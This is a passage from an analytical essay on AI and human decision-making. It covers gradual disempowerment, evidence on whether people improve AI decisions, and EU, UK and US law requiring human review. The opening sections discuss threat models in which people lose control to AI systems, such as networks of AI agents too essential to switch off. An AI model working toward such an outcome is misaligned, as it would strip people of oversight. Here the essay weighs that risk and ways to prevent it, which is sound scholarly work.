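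These percentages, including the 16.6%, are averages of people's judgments, not measured frequencies, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and they cite research in which specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did.

A "catastrophe" in this survey also differs from a permanent loss of control. It could mean more than a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. One expert objected that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would meet the financial threshold, even if society was flourishing. A slow loss of human influence, by contrast, might cause no measurable damage by 2030 and still matter a great deal later.

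One of the experts put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency at 10% without new measures and 5% with them, partly because of gradual disempowerment. Another expected millions of AI agents to form a system so essential that people could not simply turn it off to find out what had gone wrong. That expert thought the next five years might offer the best chance to prevent this, even if the worst effects came later.

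Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' paper when they discuss how AI might weaken strikes, consumer choice and voting, so their survey does not provide independent support for that paper's mechanism. The survey shows that many specialists take loss of control seriously, but not that they have found separate evidence for it.

### Why people might keep control

People already delegate most decisions to institutions and keep control by changing the rules. Voters do not judge individual benefit claims, and most could not explain how their pension fund invests, but they can elect a different government or move their savings. If a parliament can let a computer decide speeding fines and still change the law next year, perhaps it can also delegate most other decisions and keep the power to change the rules.

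This is a strong objection to treating every delegation as a loss of control. But changing the rules also takes people who can notice the problem, understand it well enough to write a better rule, and make the organisation follow it. Today, officials, journalists and judges do much of this work. If they came to rely on AI for it too, parliament might keep the power to change the rules but lose the independent advice it needs to use that power well.

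Another objection is that organisations change slowly. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of governing is open-ended. For example, a computer can check whether a benefit calculation follows the formula, but not whether the formula is fair.

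If they are right, societies will have more time to notice mistakes and adapt. The rapid rise in AI use among large US companies in 2026 only partly fits this view, although companies can use AI without delegating decisions to it. Kulveit and colleagues could also accept that adoption will be slow, because their argument is about where the process leads. A country that handed over 3% of its important decisions to AI each year would still hand over most of them within a generation.

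The delay helps only if people use it. Kapoor and his co-authors urge governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can still intervene, and want faster and more robust democratic processes. The two groups therefore disagree more about how likely the worst outcome is than about what to do now.

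*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism of gradual scenarios, which is that they tend to assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could set off strikes, unrest or a financial crisis, any of which might stop companies from building data centres. People who lost their jobs would also buy less from the firms that replaced them. Such disruption could interrupt the loss of control, but it could also lead a frightened government to automate its police.

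Owners, voters and courts can also reverse delegations. Shareholders can replace a board, and the Australian government eventually gave up Robodebt, but only after almost three years of public criticism, even though the scheme's arithmetic was simple enough for outsiders to understand. Reversal also gets harder as staff and skills disappear. Competition between countries makes it harder still, because a state that restricts AI to preserve its citizens' influence may lose economic and military power to one that doesn't.

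Ownership may protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. They still had their land, but it became a smaller part of the economy. People who own shares when AI takes over most work could lose influence in the same way if newer, AI-run businesses grow faster than the ones they own. However, the entrepreneurs who displaced the aristocracy were people too, so the example doesn't show that humanity as a whole can lose its position.

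### What would tell the views apart

More AI use would not by itself settle the disagreement, because both sides expect AI use to grow. Economic growth would not settle it either, since people could grow richer while losing influence.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These measures would show how much people had delegated. To find out whether people had also lost control, researchers would need to see what happens when people try to change something.

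| Observation | If people are losing control | If people are keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| Time between discovering a harmful automated rule and changing it | Grows as institutions automate more | Stays the same or shrinks |
| Public services in countries that come to rely on taxes from AI companies | Decline although the state can afford them | Keep pace with the country's income |
| Attempts to switch a system off for a week | Fail, or nobody dares to try | Succeed with tolerable delays |
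| New laws that AI companies or agencies oppose | Change little in practice | Change how the systems decide |

None of these tests is conclusive on its own. A government may cut services for ordinary political reasons, and one slow reform proves nothing. Results would mean more if they appeared in many countries and were stronger where institutions relied more on AI. Poland's profiling system and Robodebt each took between three and five years to end, which gives a rough baseline. The case for gradual disempowerment will be stronger if governments in the 2030s need ten years to correct comparable mistakes, and weaker if they need only six months, perhaps because AI helps auditors find errors.

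Researchers could distinguish a diffuse loss of control from control by a few people by asking who can still change a system. Suppose that neither an election nor a court ruling changes how a police force's AI chooses whom to arrest, but a phone call from the president does. The president then controls the system, and the danger is the one Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. If the president calls and the police chief replies that nobody knows how to change the system without shutting down the force, the problem is closer to gradual disempowerment.

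## Which decisions should stay with people

As long as people can change the systems their institutions use, they can choose which decisions to make themselves. There is a good case for making fewer than they do today, because people are often inconsistent. In one study of US asylum applications assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, takes this example from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who call such unwanted variation "noise". A fixed formula always gives identical applicants the same answer, although Sunstein accepts that the answer may be wrong.

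People are also slow to decide. Vos (2025), one of England's most senior judges, suggests that an injury claimant might prefer a damages figure from an AI system now to a similar one from a judge in two years, especially if they could still appeal to a human judge.

Insisting on human judgment can also do harm. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool in 2018 under pressure from residents, although it was very good at finding defective water pipes, and that the people who took over had a far lower success rate.

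### The bail study

In many US courts, a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home, partly by predicting whether that person will return to court. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known comparison of judges with a machine-learning model at this task, simulating what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* summarises an earlier version of the study. Using the model could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% and other crimes by 11.1% without increasing the number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people in jail by 42% without changing the rate of missed court dates.

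However, nobody knows whether a person who stayed in jail would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues could partly solve this problem because courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The two judges' defendants should be similar on average. Researchers can use the model to pick ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. All of these people were actually released, so researchers know whether they returned to court.

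This comparison can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. Researchers have to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. That may be wrong if, for example, a judge jailed someone for making a threat in the courtroom that the records don't mention. The gains are also simulated, so they don't show what would happen if courts adopted the model. And even if the model correctly estimates that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, somebody still has to decide whether that justifies jail.

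### When adding a person makes a system worse

Organisations often combine people with AI instead of choosing between them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average difference, measured as Hedges' g, was −0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would have scored 2.3 points lower.

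Whether people helped depended largely on how good they were at the task. In one experiment, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI alone with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

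Margondai and colleagues point out that most of those experiments used systems older than today's leading language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since analysed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read them. People again did better with AI than without it. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Newer models have therefore not removed the problem. The results vary widely between experiments, though, and matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its system would do better alone.

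In the 2026 analysis, people working with AI did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people learned whether their answers had been right, and with worse results when they didn't. A benefits officer rarely gets this feedback, because most people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

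Evidence from real institutions also suggests that people can make a system worse. Huq cites two studies in which probation officers made risk assessment tools less accurate by overriding them. He also reports that after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and, according to some studies, so did racial disparities. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding a person to every decision will make its decisions more accurate.

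### Reasons that do not depend on average accuracy

A system that makes fewer mistakes than people may still fail to give someone what they are owed. The law professor Eugene Volokh disagrees because he thinks only the result matters, not the process. He would let a machine replace a judge if expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as a human judge's.

Tasioulas replies that a court owes the losing side a justification, and that this justification should be the reasoning that actually produced the decision. He mentions software that predicts the results of US patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, the results might usually be right, but the name of a party's law firm is not a legal reason for that party to lose. A second program could write a convincing legal argument afterwards, but that argument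 would not have influenced the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes a similar objection to AI judges that rely on patterns of syntax in legal texts.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time needed for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes with an AI tool. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review and sign. After such a short review, the written reasons might not reflect the referee's own thinking or the process that produced the recommendation, even though the referee had signed the ruling.

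Huq concludes that none of four grounds is enough to support a general right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. Opacity isn't unique to machines, since nobody can see into an official's mind, and public bodies make many decisions without giving reasons. A hearing can also be humiliating if a powerful stranger hurries through someone's failings in public, so some people might prefer an impersonal machine.

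These are good reasons not to assume that human decisions are respectful or well explained. But a claimant can at least question an official who has to defend a decision, and the official may change it after hearing what the claimant says. This depends on the official having time to listen, and many don't have it.

Tasioulas also wants somebody to be answerable for each decision. The people who designed or chose a system are answerable in a general way to everyone it affects, whereas a judge is answerable for a particular ruling about a particular person. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reported that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew the judge might make more errors. He doesn't say how many extra errors would be acceptable, and the offenders' preference doesn't settle that question.

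Showing mercy and making exceptions also require discretion. Huq objects that mercy can't support a right to a human decision, since nobody is entitled to mercy. Tasioulas answers a different worry, that departing from rules only adds noise. He argues that there can be good reasons to depart from a rule, and that some of them can be written into law, such as treating an offender's remorse as grounds for a lighter sentence. Dutch officials in the childcare benefits affair needed that kind of legal permission to avoid absurd results. But Dutch officials also once used their discretion to give a girl a smaller grant because she could sew. Discretion is easier to defend if its purpose is set out in law and officials must record how they used it.

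Replacing many decision-makers with one system also changes who suffers from mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A good applicant who tries all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected everywhere. If all five use the same model and data, that chance rises to 1 in 10, although no lender has become less accurate. With real lenders, the chance is somewhere in between, because they often look at similar records.

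When every lender uses the same model, a mistake in it is easier to correct because changing that model corrects it for everyone, but somebody has to notice the mistake first. If one official grants a claim that another would refuse, the disagreement gives people a reason to look more closely. Robodebt's software made the same averaging error everywhere, and the government kept the scheme for years.

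### Four decisions compared

A camera records a car staying 40 minutes in a 30-minute bay, and a computer sends the driver a £60 fine. An official could add little, because the rule contains one number, the photographs show the times, and the council can refund a mistaken fine. People may also get used to such systems. Vos remembers a school debate about whether anyone would ever accept speed cameras, and most people there thought no one would.

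But the driver may have stayed because her passenger had a heart attack, which the camera can't detect. She needs a way to appeal to somebody who can cancel the fine. If she never receives the letter, and the council adds charges and prepares to send bailiffs, a mistake becomes much more serious. An official should then review the case, even though nobody needed to review the original fine.

If a computer pays a taxpayer too large a refund, the tax office can usually recover the money. But if the computer wrongly withholds £900 that a family needs for rent, the family may lose its home, and paying the refund six months later won't undo that. This is a reason to let the computer pay refunds by itself but require an official to review any refusal. An accusation of fraud needs more than a check of the arithmetic, because somebody has to judge intent, as the wrongful findings in Michigan showed.

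*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid, under which software may queue households for a person to review but may not reject anyone by itself. The rule protects people less when money is scarce. If the aid runs out after 800 households, the household in 900th place has in effect been rejected. Huq adds that a reviewer who overturns a correct refusal also does harm, because the money could have gone to someone in greater need. That objection is weaker for tax refunds, since paying one family doesn't usually stop the tax office from paying another.

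**Removing a child from a family.** A system estimates that a child has a 30% chance of serious harm at home. A court that removes the child can reverse its decision a year later, but the family will have lost that year together. Laws on removal tend to use open terms, such as the child's best interests, which careful people apply differently. Past cases are also hard to learn from, because nobody sees what would have happened if a removed child had stayed at home. Kleinberg and colleagues faced the same problem with jailed defendants.

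Ji argues more generally that a prediction can't settle a decision whose meaning people discover only by living with it. Vos accepts that some people might want a machine to take the emotion out of decisions about children, but he thinks society's acceptance of the outcome may matter more in such cases than whether it was right. Even Huq would not use machines for decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgments, so he and Tasioulas probably agree on this case.

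Software could still help a social worker find a hospital report that everyone had missed. Keeping the decision with people doesn't make it fair, since social workers and judges can be prejudiced against poor families. The parents need a hearing before someone who did not propose removing their child.

Accuracy challenges the case for human judgment most strongly in military strikes. Suppose automated strikes hit the wrong target 2% of the time and strikes approved by an officer did so 3% of the time. An army would need a very strong reason to accept the extra deaths just so an officer could answer for each strike.

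But such figures would be hard to trust. An army often can't inspect the place it has bombed, and a system that does well on a test range may fail in a city. The law of war also requires judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and a count of correctly identified targets can't settle that. There is a good case for having an officer with the time and evidence to refuse a planned strike. But a ship's crew may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so the commander can only limit in advance where, when and at what the defences may fire.

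### Criteria for keeping a decision with people

The four cases differ mainly in how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, how much interpretation the rule needs, and whether anyone can check the outcome.

| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Interpretation needed | Can anyone check the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Small, unless the debt grows | Yes, with a refund | Little | Usually, from photographs |
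| Tax refund | Depends on the household | Mostly, with a late payment | Little for the sum, a lot for fraud | Usually, from records |
| Removing a child | Very great | Only partly | A lot | Rarely |
| Military strike | Very great | No, if people die | A lot | Sometimes, after an investigation |

The most obvious criterion for keeping a decision with people is how much harm a mistake could do. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends that people take an active part in AI decisions at medium and high risk, and only monitor those at low risk. This is a sensible starting point, but severity alone would wrongly require a driver to take an active part in automatic emergency braking, because a mistake can kill someone. Engineers can test the brakes thousands of times, and a driver who had to approve each use would be too slow.

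It seems better to use severity and irreversibility to decide how much evidence a deployer needs before it automates a decision. The other two criteria determine whether the deployer can get that evidence. If nobody can check the outcomes, the deployer can't show that its system makes fewer mistakes than people do. If the rule needs a lot of interpretation, people may not agree on what counts as a mistake. The case for leaving a decision to a person is therefore strongest when a mistake would cause grave and lasting harm and nobody can show that a machine would make fewer mistakes.

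Bail falls between the clear cases because jail does serious harm but researchers can check at least some of the predictions. In one reasonable arrangement, a model would estimate the risk, the legislature would decide how much risk justifies jail, and a judge would hear what the defendant says the model has missed. This would also give the person and the machine different tasks, and that kind of arrangement did better in the 2026 analysis.

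### Whether control of the rules is enough

People can keep some control of a decision without making it in every case. They can set the rules, test the results, or hear appeals. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. A right to contest would be enough for most parking fines, but excluding machines from the final decision is easier to justify when the question is whether to remove a child from their family.

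Huq thinks control of the system usually matters more than human review of individual cases, even where letting people ask for a human decision is the obvious remedy. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

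Huq objects that reviewers would make new mistakes, and that appeals may come from people with more money or knowledge rather than those with the best cases. He would rather spend the time testing and repairing the system, which could help everyone it affects. He therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would also protect due process, privacy and equality.

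Random audits can lead to more corrections than appeals. Suppose a system decides 100,000 tax refunds a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If 5% of the 2,000 people affected appeal, and all of them win, appeals correct 100 mistakes. An auditor who checks 1,000 random decisions should find about 20 mistakes. If most of those have the same cause, the tax office can change the program and correct most of the 2,000.

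However, an auditor who has only the tax office's records can't find a mistake that depends on a fact missing from them. Similarly, parking records might not show that a driver was fined while a passenger was having a heart attack. Appeals can bring in those facts. Huq replies that new facts often don't matter, because many laws list in advance what an official may consider. That is true of a strict time limit, but not of a rule that allows exceptions for emergencies. People can also control the rules and use that control badly, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

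It can be enough for people to control the rules and leave individual decisions to AI, if they look for mistakes and can correct them in time. A driver wrongly fined £60 can get the money back on appeal, but an appeal can't help someone killed in a military strike.

Vos wants human judges to have the final say, because people can challenge a company's or government's decision in court but cannot appeal the last court's ruling. He also doubts that reserving these decisions for judges would be enough. If AI systems become much faster and cheaper than judges, having judges check their advice in every case may seem too expensive, and judges might simply endorse it.

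## What the law requires, and whether it secures a human decision

A law that reserves a decision for people achieves little if they simply approve what a system proposes. Legislators therefore have to specify what a person must contribute, in terms a regulator or court can check. The European Union restricts decisions made without a person, and will soon require companies to equip the people who oversee risky AI systems. Britain has loosened the restriction it inherited from the EU. The United States relies mainly on hearings, notices and guidance to federal agencies.

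### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of an online loan application qualifies, but choosing which shoe advertisement to show someone normally doesn't.

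An organisation may automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve" on each case, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018. The regulators count a person's involvement only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The officer with eight seconds per claim would fail that test, because she has no time to consider the payslip.

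The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that no person had meaningfully taken part in the decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court agreed in three of the four cases, because Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber had to prove that its review was real, which matters because only Uber knew how its reviewers worked.

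However, Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision only if it is solely automated. If a person plays a meaningful part in refusing a loan, the applicant does not have that right. An applicant refused by a careless employee can therefore have weaker rights under Article 22 than one refused by a computer.

### When a credit score is the decision

Two companies can also each say that the other made the decision, so that neither takes responsibility. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay, but it doesn't grant or refuse loans itself. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld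 the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

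The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under those rules, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody has objected.

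The Court considered the influence that the person in the loop has on the result rather than their formal position, much as Baum and Laux recommend. But it did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores clearly draws strongly on the score. If its staff read payslips and refuse only 600, it probably doesn't, but a lender that refuses 850 cannot be sure whether it does.

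The judgment also divides the remedy between the two companies. An employee of the credit agency can correct a score but can't grant a loan, so an applicant who wins against the agency must still go back to the lender.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice made it harder for companies to withhold information by claiming trade secrets. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

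### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would affect the exception that allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract. At present, an organisation may struggle to show that automation is necessary if an employee could have made the decision equally well. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough to rule out the exception.

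Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposal to four past workplace cases. Turki reports that they concluded it would have strengthened Uber's position, because Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The existing safeguard of human intervention on request would still have been valuable to a driver whose account Uber had closed, but it would have come after the driver had lost work.

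The digital rights network EDRi (2026) and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, called the change to the contract exception the Commission's most useful clarification of the article. This view has some merit. A person could in theory make almost any decision, so a strict reading of "necessary" would leave the exception with little to cover.

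National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, have mostly sided with the critics. Their first draft dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In April 2026 they restored an amendment but kept the prohibition and the wording of all three exceptions, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) sets out. They moved the point about human alternatives to a recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding by itself but can influence how courts read a law. Barczentewicz found the same arrangement in the draft of 21 May, which also included a request for the EU's data protection board to write guidelines on Article 22.

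The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position probably keeps the approach of the two spring drafts, but negotiators can still change it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks begin once the European Parliament has its own position. In mid-November the package was still before Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

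Another part of the Commission's package would give companies more grounds to resist requests made under the GDPR's right of access, for example if a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. This could matter as much to people who suspect that a human review was nominal, because a right to review is hard to enforce if they can't find out what the reviewer saw. Six Uber drivers used the right of access to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose some of this information. The Commission expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

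### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Article 22 of the GDPR specifies when a person must be available. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with what that person needs. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. They include systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or determine who is eligible for public benefits.

Article 14 is about design. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

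- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It makes some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

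Article 26 covers deployers, such as a bank that uses a high-risk system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them.

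These duties match much of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. The power to override is causal power, and understanding the system is part of epistemic access. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects an employee from a bad appraisal after an override. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, in which case the office with eight seconds per claim would break the law. Until a court or regulator says so, a deployer can argue that a trained officer who is able to override the system is enough.

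The duty concerning automation bias is weak for a similar reason. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on providers and on making overseers aware of the bias. But much of the bias comes from workload and work setting, which the deployer controls.

### Why the AI Act's duties start later

Both articles were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the new regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

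The legislators said they postponed the date mainly because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply and the national authorities that should supervise providers were both late. They also thought keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than was justified. A company that redesigned its software in July 2026 might have had to redesign it again when the standards came out.

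Critics reply that the delay hurts people, since companies continue to use the systems in the meantime. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about the postponement and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. Turki reports that more than 100 civil society organisations attacked the wider Omnibus package as an attempt to "covertly dismantle" Europe's protections against digital threats.

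The legislators' case for delaying Article 14 is much stronger than their case for delaying Article 26. A provider may well need a standard to know whether an interface is adequate for detecting malfunctions, but a bank can choose a trained employee and give her the authority to reverse a refusal without one. The legislators could have delayed the design duties and kept more of the deployers' duties on schedule, although deployers would still have had to oversee systems that providers had not yet made easy to oversee.

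The legislators left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

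An exemption for older systems could matter more than the 16 months. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A lender could therefore install a scoring system in 2029 that doesn't have to meet them, because another lender bought the same model in November 2027. Providers update AI systems often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption. But the exemption gives providers a reason to avoid significant changes, including some that would make their systems easier to oversee.

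### Britain's change of default

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Under the new rules, an organisation can generally make significant decisions by automated means without relying on one of three narrow exceptions, though it still needs a lawful reason to use the personal data. Restrictions like the old ones still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

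The government argued that the old rule was unclear and discouraged useful automation. The change makes little difference to an applicant who would have received the same safeguards under the contract exception. It matters more to people who don't know they can ask for a review, or who can't wait for one, because the law no longer prohibits automated decisions by default.

The British law improves on the EU's in one respect. The legislation itself defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a nominal reviewer doesn't take the decision outside the rules. However, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which cases count as having such involvement. A government could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time, or to accept much weaker review.

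### Hearings and guidance in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its strongest protection comes from the Constitution, which bars the government from depriving people of liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments in New York. The city let recipients object in writing before it stopped their benefits, but gave them a hearing only afterwards.

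The Court held that the hearing must come before benefits stop, because a person who qualifies for welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting. The recipient must receive notice of the reasons and be able to speak in person, present evidence and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official who did not take part in the original decision must then decide based on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons. The Court thought letters were not enough, partly because a recipient writing a letter can't see which points the official considers important and respond to them.

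This provides a much fuller human decision than Article 22 does, but in far fewer cases. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce mistakes, and the burden on the government. A more accurate system could therefore weaken the case for a hearing. Due process also doesn't generally bind private companies, and it protects people who already receive a benefit more clearly than those applying for one.

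Courts have applied due process to software. In 2016 a federal court in Idaho found that the state had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The ruling concerned both the formula's quality and people's chances to challenge it, so due process can also support the kind of right Huq favours, to a well-calibrated decision.

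Federal agencies have more specific guidance in M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices. They must test a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected must be able to get a timely human review and appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

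These requirements include testing and training as well as naming a reviewer. But the memorandum directs agencies and doesn't give a refused applicant a right to sue. A later administration can replace it without Congress's approval, as the current one did with its predecessor's guidance in 2025. The WISeR pilot requires clinicians to review refusals, but its payment system rewards refusals.

### California's test for a real reviewer

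California's privacy agency defines human involvement unusually precisely. From 1 January 2027, its rules will cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, health care and lending. Human involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

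The officer with eight seconds analyses only the proposed outcome, so her involvement wouldn't count. Her colleague who loses marks for every override is a harder case, because she meets all three requirements and the definition doesn't cover what happens to her if she uses her authority.

When the rules apply, a business must explain the technology before using it and, if people ask, tell them how it worked in their case. It must usually let them opt out, but it can refuse if it offers an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably offer appeals instead. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders and credit agencies handle under federal law, so the rules will do less for borrowers than the mention of lending suggests.

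### Green's objection to human oversight rules

All these laws assume that a suitable person with the right powers can catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials remain free to override an algorithm, and some tried to make human involvement "meaningful", for instance through training or explanations.

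Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling the two apart. Explanations often don't help and can make people trust a system more when it is wrong. The experiments on combining people with AI support much of this, though they also show that people who are good at a task can improve the result.

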